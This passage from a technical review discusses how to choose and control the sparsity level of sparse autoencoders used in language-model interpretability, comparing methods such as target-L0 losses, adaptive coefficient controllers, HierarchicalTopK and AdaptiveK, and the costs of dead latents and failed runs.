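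Even an SAE trained at the true L0 can learn the wrong latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active on average. With a target L0 of 20, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The test is very hard, with 32 features per dimension, and its results don't contradict the claim that a wrong L0 does damage. But they do mean a sweep over $k$ could find a best value at which the latents are still wrong.

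Some users may care more about a particular task than about finding true features. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses an SAE with 128 latents to estimate causal effects from text, and tries $k$ = 8, 16, 32 and 64. Lower values generally gave more accurate estimates, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often at higher values. The paper suggests choosing $k$ according to whether accurate estimates or reliable intervals matter more.

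In other cases $k$ hardly matters. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to guide the creation of training data, and reports that the method is not very sensitive to $k$ between 10 and 40 on Llama 3.1 8B. These values are far below 200, so the result doesn't test the elbow, but it suggests that people using SAEs for a similar purpose can skip the sweep.

### Paraphrases favour a lower k

The paraphrase study from the previous section, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, gives a reason to keep $k$ low. It measures sensitivity, the probability that an active latent stays active when the text is paraphrased. Its 27 TopK SAEs, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, have 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents and a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128. The table gives the sensitivity of rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), averaged over widths and seeds. It also gives the share of texts on which the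 last latent in the top $k$ was less than 0.01 above the next one.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell by 14.8 percentage points, but the reconstruction error of the widest SAEs also fell, from 1.35 to 0.89. Width changed sensitivity by only about 2 points.

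The near-ties help explain the fall. A higher $k$ moves the cut-off down to where many latents have almost the same pre-activation, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In the widest SAE with $k$ = 128, 94% of the active latents closest to the cut-off were no longer active after the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers trained the SAEs on single tokens, but for the paraphrase test they averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector. That average probably contains weak traces of many features, which could put more latents close to the cut-off than a single token would. Second, the group of rare latents changes with $k$, so the comparison is partly between different latents. In the widest SAE, the average latent is active on 0.26% of tokens at $k$ = 32, below the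 group's 0.5% limit, but on 1.04% at $k$ = 128, above the limit.

A bigger concern is that sensitivity fell during training. With 12,288 latents and $k$ = 128, it was 79.3% after 200,000 tokens, 74.8% after 1 million and 58.5% after 10 million, while reconstruction kept improving. Selecting SAEs by sensitivity alone would mean choosing the one with the least training, so sensitivity, like reconstruction error, can't be the only guide to $k$.

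The study also proposes a fix that keeps $k$ at 128. It adds a loss that trains latents active on a text to stay above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used for tuning, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 points with almost no change in reconstruction. But the loss requires choosing a weight and a window size, and the study tested 16 combinations with five seeds each, or 80 runs. Every combination helped on GPT-2, so later users might not need to repeat the search. On Gemma 2 9B, however, the chosen setting had almost no effect.

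### Do the two findings conflict?

$c_{\text{dec}}$ depends on the decoder's directions, while sensitivity depends on which latents the encoder selects. A latent can have the right direction and still drop in and out of the top 128 when the wording changes. Raising $k$ could therefore improve the directions while making the selection less stable.

The two results may not disagree about $k$, because the true L0 of GPT-2's layer 8 is unknown. If it is below 32, both imply that 128 is too high, but if it is near 200, one favors a lower $k$ and the other a higher one. Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the 27 SAEs would help settle this without any new training.

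If the best $k$ for learning directions differs from the best $k$ for stable activations, a $k$ that is somewhat too high seems the safer mistake, because weak, unstable activations can be ignored after training, while wrong directions require a new run. A team could train at $k$ = 200 to get good directions, switch to a fixed threshold as Gao and colleagues did, and raise it until the remaining activations are stable enough. This is untested as a remedy for activations that change under paraphrase, but trying several thresholds takes far less compute than training several SAEs.

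### When L0 settles by itself

The toy experiments also had a surprising result that counts against fixing $k$ at all. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model with Anthropic's loss, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$.

The data help explain why. According to the accompanying post, active features in this model have a value of about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so almost every active feature is above 0.55, while inactive ones are at zero. For activations of that size, Anthropic's penalty roughly counts the active latents. The rule from the first section therefore applies approximately, and a latent is worth keeping if its squared value exceeds $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ up to about 0.3 then keeps almost all the real activations.

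Without that gap, L0 would not settle. The table applies the same rule to the toy model and to an invented version in which the values of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| λ | L0 with values close to 1 | L0 with values from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.16 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.36 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The penalty also reduces the pressure to mix features. With TopK, an SAE that has used its $k$ latents can't activate another, so it can only represent a missing feature by tilting the latents it has. With JumpReLU, it can activate another latent, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss. If leaving out a feature adds an error of about 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, activating the correct latent gives a lower loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit Anthropic's training method, and suspect that letting the gradient through the threshold also reach the encoder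 helps because the two can then adjust together.

In such a model, if L0 barely changes while $\lambda$ changes several-fold, the data probably contain about that many clearly active features. TopK avoids tuning $\lambda$ but can't provide this evidence, because a TopK SAE with $k$ = 5 has an L0 of 5 whatever the data are like. If L0 is stable over a wide enough range of $\lambda$, a single run at a default $\lambda$ would also reach the right L0, with no search over $\lambda$ or $k$.

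It isn't clear that language models have such a plateau. The plot of L0 against $\lambda$ in *Sparse but Wrong* comes from the toy model. On Gemma, the JumpReLU SAEs had L0s ranging from low to very high, so $\lambda$ could still push L0 far from 200. The evidence from Gemma is indirect. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ than BatchTopK SAEs and did better at probing, perhaps because each latent's threshold stays near its correct value.

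Real activations probably also lack the gap that produces the plateau, given the false positives that JumpReLU thresholds were meant to remove. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the values of active features vary more, and every design became worse at detecting them because weak activations were hard to tell from the noise of overlapping directions. In a language model, the true L0 may depend on whether we define a very weak trace of a concept as active.

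L0 can also plateau far from the true number of active features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions. In one version of the data, about six features are active on average. As $\lambda$ rose tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001, L0 stayed between 75 and 80, more than 12 times the true value, and at 0.01 it rose to 122. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latents mostly didn't match the features.

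This penalty differs from Anthropic's, and two choices may exaggerate the gap. Plascencia counted every activation above 0.00000001 as active, however little it contributed. The penalties were also weak. If directions were at right angles, even the strongest penalty would switch off only activations below 0.01, while the real features had values between 1 and 2. A stronger penalty might have brought L0 closer to six, but someone who saw only the steady L0 and the low error would have had no reason to try a stronger penalty.

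On a language model, a JumpReLU user could look for a plateau by training with Anthropic's loss at $\lambda$ = 5, 10, 20 and 40. If L0 stalls somewhere instead of falling by a similar proportion at each step, that L0 is worth checking with $c_{\text{dec}}$ and a probing test. A team already sweeping $\lambda$ to draw a trade-off curve can look for a plateau without extra runs. A TopK sweep of the same size can provide the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve and the probing scores, but it can't reveal a plateau in L0 because the team sets L0 directly.

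## Can the sparsity level be set within a single run?

The sparsity level can be set within a single run if the experimenter already knows which L0 to aim for. A target in the loss, or a sparsity coefficient that adjusts itself, can bring a JumpReLU or L1 SAE to a chosen L0. A single TopK SAE can also learn to work at many values of $k$. Other methods let each input set its own number of active latents. They are presented as a way to avoid tuning $k$, but each has another setting that largely determines L0.

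### Adding a target to the loss

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest replacing the usual penalty with one that grows with the distance from a target $T$:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{L_0}{T} - 1 \right)^2$$

A JumpReLU SAE can be trained toward a chosen number of active latents by changing only the loss, because the straight-through estimator already provides a gradient for that number. "Jumping Ahead" tests such a loss on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with $\lambda = 1$. The SAEs ended close to their targets, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that from the ordinary loss. The paper shows no results for other values of $\lambda$.

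The formula suggests that $\lambda$ still matters. The slope of the penalty,

$$\frac{2\lambda}{T} \left( \frac{L_0}{T} - 1 \right),$$

is the price of one more active latent, which is what the ordinary sparsity coefficient sets directly. At the target this price is zero, so nothing stops the SAE from activating more latents to reduce its error. L0 therefore settles a little above $T$, where the price is high enough.

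Suppose the target L0 is 64 and an ordinary run would need a coefficient of 0.001 to stay near it. With $\lambda = 1$, the effective coefficient reaches 0.001 at an L0 of 66, which is close enough for most purposes, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it doesn't reach 0.001 until L0 is about 84. These figures assume activations scaled to length one. For vectors of length 30, the squared error is 900 times larger, so $\lambda = 1$ would be far too weak.

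The published formula uses the count for each input, not the average over a batch. Its average over many tokens is therefore the sum of the squared distance of the mean L0 from the target and the variance of L0 between tokens, both divided by $T^2$. The variance term pushes every token towards the same number of latents, as TopK does. Applying the penalty to the batch average would avoid this.

McDougall and colleagues used L0 targets on a much larger scale for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, to train SAEs in small, medium and large L0 bands. Since each band is a range, missing the target by a few percent matters little. The method avoids runs that land outside the bands, but each band still needs a separate run at every place in the model.

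### When L0 misses the target

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs that add random noise to each latent before deciding whether it is active. For their JumpReLU version they used the squared target loss, with a target of 256 and 2,048 latents, on a one-layer language model. The table shows the average L0 at several noise levels:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Final L0 |
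|---|---|
| No noise | 270 |
| 0.05 | 270 |
| 0.14 | 268 |
| 0.17 | 319 |
| 0.22 | 331 |
| 0.37 | 203 |
| 0.61 | 122 |

Even without noise, L0 is 5% above the target, as expected if the sparsity penalty is zero at the target. L0 varied little between seeds, so the larger misses aren't due to chance. Baker and Li think that strong noise pushes pre-activations below the threshold faster than the loss can lower the threshold. They don't explain why moderate noise has the opposite effect.

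The misses also led to 20 extra runs. Baker and Li wanted to know whether reconstruction gets worse when noise changes which latents are active, but L0 was changing too. They added four noise levels, with five seeds each, to get more SAEs of similar L0. The correlation between reconstruction and stable selection was 0.96 across all ten noise levels, but −0.55 among the seven with similar L0. Without the extra runs, they could easily have mistaken an effect of L0 for an effect of unstable selection.

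Ordinary SAEs don't add noise, so misses this large are probably rare. But the loss only penalizes missing the target L0, so it makes sense to measure L0 after training. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 fixed under the same noise.

### Adjusting λ during training

For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the ordinary penalty and wrote a controller that adjusts its coefficient after every batch. The controller multiplies $\lambda$ by a number $m$, which it updates in four steps:

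1. It updates a running average of L0, in which the new batch has a weight of 1%.
2. It updates a running average of how fast that figure is changing, in which the newest change has a weight of 5%.
3. It calculates an adjustment from the relative distance between the average $\bar{L}_0$ and the target:

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \times g \times \tanh\!\left( 10 \times \frac{|\bar{L}_0 - T|}{T} \right)$$

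4. It multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ if L0 is too high and by $1 - \Delta$ if L0 is too low, keeping $m$ between 0.01 and 100.

The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which helps to prevent overshooting.

If the target is 25 and L0 is stuck at 50, $\Delta$ is about 0.0003 and $\lambda$ doubles in about 2,300 batches, just over 1% of a standard run on this benchmark. If L0 is already falling, doubling $\lambda$ would take about 231,000 batches, longer than the whole run. The controller therefore raises $\lambda$ quickly only when L0 stalls above the target.

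This method keeps changing $\lambda$ while L0 is off target, so unlike the squared loss, it has no built-in tendency to settle above the target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45, and report that it matches L0 precisely across designs. For L1 SAEs, they raise the coefficient steadily over a third of the run before switching the controller on.

The controller replaces one number, $\lambda$, with two smoothing factors, three numbers that set the size of the adjustment, and two limits on $m$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report testing other values. The same values worked for both designs and on several variants of the data, which suggests they aren't fragile, but all those runs had about 100,000 batches or more. Because $\Delta$ limits the change per batch, a run with fewer batches may need a larger adjustment. With 32,768 vectors per batch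 instead of 1,024, the same amount of data would give about 6,100 batches, and $\lambda$ could rise at most sixfold.

How L0 reaches its target may matter too. In a toy experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*, when L0 started too low and then rose to the correct value, many latents stayed wrong. A controller that approaches its target from below might cause the same damage, which would not be visible in the final L0. Starting with a small $\lambda$ and letting L0 fall to the target seems safer.

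### Training one SAE for many values of k

Setting a target L0 avoids the runs otherwise needed to find it, but a trade-off curve still takes one run per point. Training a single SAE for several sparsity levels could replace those runs with one.

Gao and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2024, called Multi-TopK. A TopK SAE becomes specialised to its training $k$ and reconstructs less well when a user lets more latents through. Multi-TopK adds the error from a second, less sparse reconstruction to the loss:

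$$L(k) + \frac{L(4k)}{8}$$

For $k = 32$, the training loss adds the error from reconstructing each input with its 32 largest latents to one eighth of the error from reconstructing it with its 128 largest. Gao and colleagues found this enough for good reconstruction across all values of $k$, though results at the chosen $k$ were slightly worse than with plain TopK. They introduced two new settings, the multiple of 4 and the weight of 1/8, and don't appear to have reported results for other values.

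Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*, include every value of $k$ up to a maximum $K$. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the latents by size and adds them to the reconstruction one at a time. The loss is the average error over all these partial reconstructions:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

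Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest latents. In the invented six-latent SAE, "flooded" has activations of 3.0, 0.7 and 0.2. If the latents' directions are at right angles, the error is 0.53 after one latent, 0.04 after two and zero after three, so the loss for $K = 3$ is their average, 0.19. The largest latent contributes to all three reconstructions and the smallest to only one, so training puts the most weight on the strongest latents.

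Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE, with $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using a billion tokens. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at $k$ = 32, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU SAEs trained at several sparsity coefficients. The single SAE matched or beat the separate ones in explained variance at every sparsity level up to 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32.

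An ordinary SAE trained at $k = 128$ works badly at a smaller $k$. One reason seems to be that many of its latents almost never rank high enough to activate. HierarchicalTopK kept far more of its latents in use when $k$ was reduced.

The extra reconstructions add very little to training time, because a running sum produces all of them in a single pass. Balagansky and colleagues report 10.05 milliseconds per step, against 10.48 for Gao and colleagues' TopK code. That speed-up comes from better code, not from the new loss. With the same optimisation, plain TopK took 9.92 milliseconds, which makes HierarchicalTopK about 1% slower. It could therefore replace three TopK runs at roughly a third of the compute. (The whole project took about 20 GPU-days, including preliminary experiments.)

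Balagansky and colleagues tested how many values of $k$ the loss needs. Using only every eighth value made no visible difference. Using only 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction clearly worse below 128, although it improved results above 128. They weighted all the terms equally and didn't vary $K$.

The choice of $K$ matters because HierarchicalTopK's benefit ends at $K$. Above an L0 of 128, BatchTopK continued to improve up to about 512, but HierarchicalTopK did not. On the same layer, the decoder-similarity measure from the previous section pointed to an L0 of about 200, so a $K$ of 128 may have been too low.

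If *Sparse but Wrong* is right that a low $k$ makes latents mix features, HierarchicalTopK might cause the same mixing even with a large $K$, because its loss always includes low values of $k$. In the two-feature example from the previous section, correct latents give an average error of 0.4 at $k = 1$ and zero at $k = 2$, so the hierarchical loss is 0.2. With an even mixture as the second latent, the error is zero at both values. Plain TopK with $k = 2$ therefore has zero loss for both solutions, but the hierarchical loss is lower for the mixture. The interpretability scores show no obvious sign of mixing, but they don't test for it directly.

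### Choosing k from the length of the input

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to derive the number of active latents from the input itself. If the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the list of latent values $f$ has the same length as the input $x$. Their activation function, top-AFA, therefore ranks the latents by size and keeps however many bring the length of $f$ closest to that of $x$. An extra loss term pulls the two lengths together:

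$$\lambda_{\text{AFA}} \big( \lVert f \rVert - \lVert x \rVert \big)^2$$

Top-AFA removes $k$, but it doesn't favour a small number of latents. For "flooded", the input has a length of 3.09. The largest latent alone gives a length of 3.00, the two largest give 3.08 and all three give 3.09, so top-AFA keeps all three, even though the third adds only about 0.01.

The theory is also of little use for real SAEs, whose directions overlap. Lee and colleagues prove limits on how far the two lengths can differ, but the upper limit is meaningful only if the largest overlap between any two directions is below about one divided by the number of latents, or 0.00008 for their 12,288 latents. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions overlap by about 0.03 on average.

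Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32 and report results for five weights at each of three layers of GPT-2 small. The table gives some of them, with the error as a share of the error from a simple baseline:

| Weight | L0 at layer 6 | Error at layer 6 | L0 at layer 8 | Error at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 | 2,419 | 0.00017 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 | 2,104 | 0.00021 |
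| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 | 1,973 | 0.00018 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 | 1,579 | 0.0033 |

The weight strongly affects L0, much as a sparsity coefficient does, and its effect varies between layers. Reducing it from 1/32 to 1/128 cuts L0 by a factor of more than six at layer 6 but only 1.3 at layer 8. Lowering the weight is also a poor way to make an SAE sparser, since at layer 6 the error at an L0 of 315 is five times that of a TopK SAE with $k$ = 256.

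The paper's claim that top-AFA matches or beats TopK without tuning $k$ relies on the high-L0 results. At layer 6, top-AFA with the default weight has an error of 0.000164, compared with 0.000165 for a BatchTopK SAE with half as many active latents. At layer 8, top-AFA with the default weight does worse than TopK with $k$ = 1,024. All of these SAEs have more active latents than the 768 numbers they reconstruct, which is far too many for most interpretability work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on tuning the weight, and that they don't know why moving away from 1/32 makes results worse than TopK's.

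### Choosing k from the complexity of the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, use more latents for more complex text. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to score 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the language model's activation on the last token of each passage. The SAE converts the predicted score into a value of $k$:

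$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}}$$

Here $c$ is the complexity score rescaled from 0 to 1, and $s$ sets how sharply $k$ rises with it. With the defaults $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and $s = 6$, the simplest possible text gets 34 latents and the most complex gets 306.

Yao and colleagues say that AdaptiveK removes the need for extensive tuning and separate runs at different sparsity levels. They tested several settings on Gemma 2 2B, which makes AdaptiveK the most thoroughly checked of these methods. Changing $s$ from 2 to 12 raised the average $k$ from 188 to 232 but barely affected reconstruction. Varying the weight of the probe's loss between 0.5 and 1 had little effect. Replacing the formula with an exponential one lowered the average $k$ from 214 to 144.

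The maximum matters much more:

| Maximum k | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 480 | 313 | 0.768 |
| 640 | 415 | 0.789 |

The average $k$ stays at about two-thirds of $k_{\max}$, so choosing $k_{\max}$ is nearly the same as choosing $k$. Reconstruction keeps improving as $k_{\max}$ rises, as it does with $k$ in ordinary TopK, so it doesn't show where to stop. The training loss also includes an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.005, a setting that ordinary TopK doesn't need. Yao and colleagues report no test of that weight or of $k_{\min}$.

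At equal L0, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs, including BatchTopK, which also lets $k$ vary between inputs but needs no labels. However, the SAEs were trained on only 250,000 vectors, one per passage, or about 15 for each of their 16,384 latents. The advantage may not last in training runs that use hundreds of millions of vectors.

The reported saving in time is also hard to interpret. AdaptiveK took 11,084 minutes to train on Gemma 2 2B, compared with roughly 13,800 to 14,000 for one run of each other design. Yao and colleagues calculate that training another design at six sparsity levels would take more than six times as long. But those six runs would produce six SAEs with different average L0s, while the AdaptiveK run produces one SAE with one average L0. Yao and colleagues also treat labelling as a separate preparation step. The labels can be used for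 any language model, so a large project could spread that work over many models. Using only the last token also takes a lot of compute, because the language model has to process about 1,000 tokens for each vector the SAE learns from.

### Reaching an L0 and knowing which to choose

The table lists the settings that each method introduces and which of them its inventors tested.

| Method | New settings | Sensitivity tested? |
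|---|---|---|
| Target-L0 loss | Target, weight of the squared penalty | No |
| λ controller | Target, two smoothing factors, three adjustment settings, two limits | No |
| Multi-TopK | Second k and its weight | Apparently not |
| HierarchicalTopK | Largest k, spacing of the values in the loss | Spacing only |
| Top-AFA | Weight of the length-matching loss | Yes, and results depend on it heavily |
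| AdaptiveK | Smallest and largest k, steepness, mapping formula, complexity labels, weights for the L1, probe and drift penalties | Largest k, steepness, mapping and probe weight |

The target loss or the controller could reduce the hypothetical four-run search for a $\lambda$ that gives an L0 of 64 to one run, if the default settings work. TopK and BatchTopK already allow this with fewer settings, so a target is mainly useful to people who prefer JumpReLU or L1 SAEs for other reasons.

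None of this shows that 64 is a good target for L0. If a model has a correct L0, as discussed in the previous section, a controller will reach a wrong target just as precisely as the right one. Of these methods, only Top-AFA tries to derive L0 from theory. At the recommended weight, it gives an L0 of around 2,000 for GPT-2 small, ten times the estimate of about 200 for two larger models.

HierarchicalTopK could reduce the compute needed for the search. A team could train one SAE with a high $K$, such as 512, and run its probing tests at many values of $k$ without any more training. The decoder-similarity measure wouldn't help, because the SAE has the same decoder at every $k$. The best $k$ for an SAE trained on all values at once may not be the best for one trained at a single value, so the team would still need to check with a few ordinary runs near the chosen $k$.

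## What do failed runs, dead latents and repeated seeds cost?

Even with good settings and a known target for L0, one run may not be enough. A run can diverge and produce nothing, or finish with most of its latents dead. The team may find a mistake afterwards and have to train again. If the run succeeds, anyone who wants to know how much of the result is due to chance has to repeat it with new seeds. Papers report all of these problems but rarely give the failure rate, so outsiders can estimate the cost of dead latents and repeats much better than the cost of failed runs.

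### Divergence and undefined losses

Training diverges when each update overshoots by more than the last. In the simplest case, every update multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The distance halves at every step if $\eta c$ is 0.5, but grows by half if $\eta c$ is 2.5, which makes it more than 3,000 times larger after 20 steps. The Adam optimiser is more complicated, but it also has a learning rate above which training fails.

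When Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 activations, runs at higher learning rates became unstable or diverged until they added gradient clipping, which keeps one unusual batch from changing the weights too much. Clipping also substantially changed their results with a limited compute budget, though not the error at convergence. A team that adds clipping halfway through a project may therefore have to repeat its earlier compute-limited runs to keep the comparison fair.

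A loss can also become NaN ("not a number"), for example when the code divides zero by zero. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single bad value can spread through the gradient to all the weights. Gao and colleagues found that the AuxK loss, the extra loss that revives dead latents, "very occasionally" became NaN at large scale. Their code sets the AuxK loss to zero whenever this happens, so they lose one step of that loss instead of the whole run. They don't explain the cause, but one possibility is that they rescale this loss separately for each token, and the scale might sometimes be close to zero.

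How much compute a failed run wastes depends mostly on its size and on how recently the team saved a copy of the weights. The 42 runs behind the learning-rate rule for TopK together took less than 1% of the compute of the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. If that large run had diverged halfway with no usable copy, it would have wasted at least 50 times the compute of the whole search. This favors searching at small scale, but doing so doesn't remove the risk, since instability on GPT-4 had not shown up on GPT-2 small.

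### What a live latent costs

A run with many dead latents still produces an SAE, but a smaller one than the team paid for. If a run costs $C$ and a share $d$ of its $n$ latents is dead, the cost per live latent is

$$\frac{C}{n(1-d)}$$

which is $1/(1-d)$ times the nominal cost per latent. This treats a dead latent as being as expensive as a live one, which is roughly right. The encoder has to calculate every latent's pre-activation on every token, and even in code that skips inactive latents elsewhere, a live latent adds extra work only on the few tokens where it is active.

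The best-known case of dead latents is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2024), which trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million latents in the largest SAE were alive, so each live latent cost about 2.8 times (34/12) the nominal cost per latent.

Even 2.8 may be too low, because it assumes that an SAE with 12 million live latents and no dead ones would have needed the same number of tokens. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If that applied here, the smaller SAE would also have needed about half as many tokens, and the factor would be 5.6. But nobody can choose in advance to train only the latents that will survive, and a real SAE with 12 million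 latents would probably have had some dead ones too.

Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they trained without countermeasures, and only 7% in their largest SAE, which used the AuxK loss and started the encoder as a copy of the decoder. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a test with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and the second from 16 million latents on GPT-4. But they also compared the countermeasures with each other in the GPT-2 test, and they attribute most of the improvement to these two together.

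Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their baselines, a Gated SAE trained with its original loss. About 40% of its latents were dead at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so they left it out of the plot of dead latents for that layer. They disclose this in the caption, and it doesn't weaken their argument, but someone who looks only at the plot sees only the designs that worked. This baseline was also the only method in the comparison that used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. A modified loss avoided the problem without resampling.

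| SAE | Latents | Dead | Cost per live latent ÷ nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, with countermeasures | 16 million | 7% | 1.1 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, original Gated loss | 131,000 | about 40% | 1.7 |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | about 65% | 2.8 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, TopK without AuxK, L0 of 128 | 131,000 | 80% | 5.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, no countermeasures | 2 million | up to 90% | up to 10 |

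These rates also depend on how long a latent must go without activating before it counts as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check 1 million samples, Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and Chaudhry and colleagues use about 41 million tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. A latent that activates at random, on average once in 5 million tokens, has an 82% chance of looking dead in the first test, 14% in the second and almost none in the third. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a latent alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, regardless of how often it activates.

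The AuxK loss doesn't always prevent dead latents either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even with this loss, dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still activated occasionally, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

In a Matryoshka SAE, some latents stay dead partly because AuxK trains them on the wrong error. The first 128 latents in this design have to reconstruct the input without the others, and they leave a large error, but the standard AuxK loss trains every dead latent on the much smaller error of the full SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a version with a separate loss for each group of latents, which reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

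### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues call the death of latents "feature starvation" and argue that unvaried data isn't its only cause. For a given decoder and L1 penalty, every input has an ideal set of latent values. If two latents have nearly parallel directions, a tiny change in the input can move the ideal solution from one latent to the other. An SAE's encoder is a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so it can't reproduce these jumps. According to the paper, training then pushes a latent's pre-activation below zero, where the ReLU passes no gradient and the latent can't recover.

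An experiment on artificial data supports the link between dead latents and overlapping directions. Each data point combined 16 of 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. Few latents died when the directions were independent, but 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 16 were dead when all the directions shared a large common component. This is not direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, because TopK has no L1 penalty. The paper's simpler explanation for TopK is that similar latents compete for the same $k$ places and the same few keep being selected.

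The proposed cure, the AEN-SAE, adds a penalty on squared activations with weight $\lambda_2$. This makes the ideal solution change smoothly. If two inputs are a distance $r$ apart, their ideal latent values differ by at most

$$\frac{r}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

With the chosen $\lambda_2$ of 0.0001, the limit is about $35r$. The inputs from Pythia-70M have a length of about 23, so the proof allows moving an input by a length of 1 to change the latents by more than the length of the whole input. The actual change may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that at the settings used.

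The other part of the fix is a separate L1 weight for each latent, which Chaudhry and colleagues explain inconsistently. At one point, they credit the fuller use of the latents to a stronger penalty on very active ones, but their formula gives those latents the smallest weights. The formula may even kill latents that start slowly, so training begins with equal weights and gradually phases in the unequal ones.

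The results on language models are mixed:

| Model and target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
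| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The AEN-SAE usually keeps more latents alive, but it reconstructs activations less accurately in every row. On Llama, TopK with about 16,000 live latents at an L0 of 32 explains more variance than the AEN-SAE with about 80,000 at an L0 of 128, so cost per live latent is a poor measure of value by itself. Chaudhry and colleagues reply that the two designs have different priorities and that many of the live TopK latents are near-copies of each other.

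The comparison also uses a TopK baseline that lacks the AuxK loss and apparently the matched initialization of the encoder and decoder, the two measures that Gao and colleagues found most effective at preventing dead latents. Its death rate of 80% to 88% is close to what they saw without countermeasures, so it is weak evidence about TopK SAEs as most people train them.

Even the AEN-SAE had 39% to 55% dead latents on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be too rare to train a latent in about 400 million tokens. If so, changing the loss would not revive those latents, and the team would need more data or fewer latents.

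### Mistakes that surface after training

A run can finish normally and still have to be repeated because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. Such a run can cost more than one that diverges, because the team has already paid for the whole run and perhaps for many others like it.

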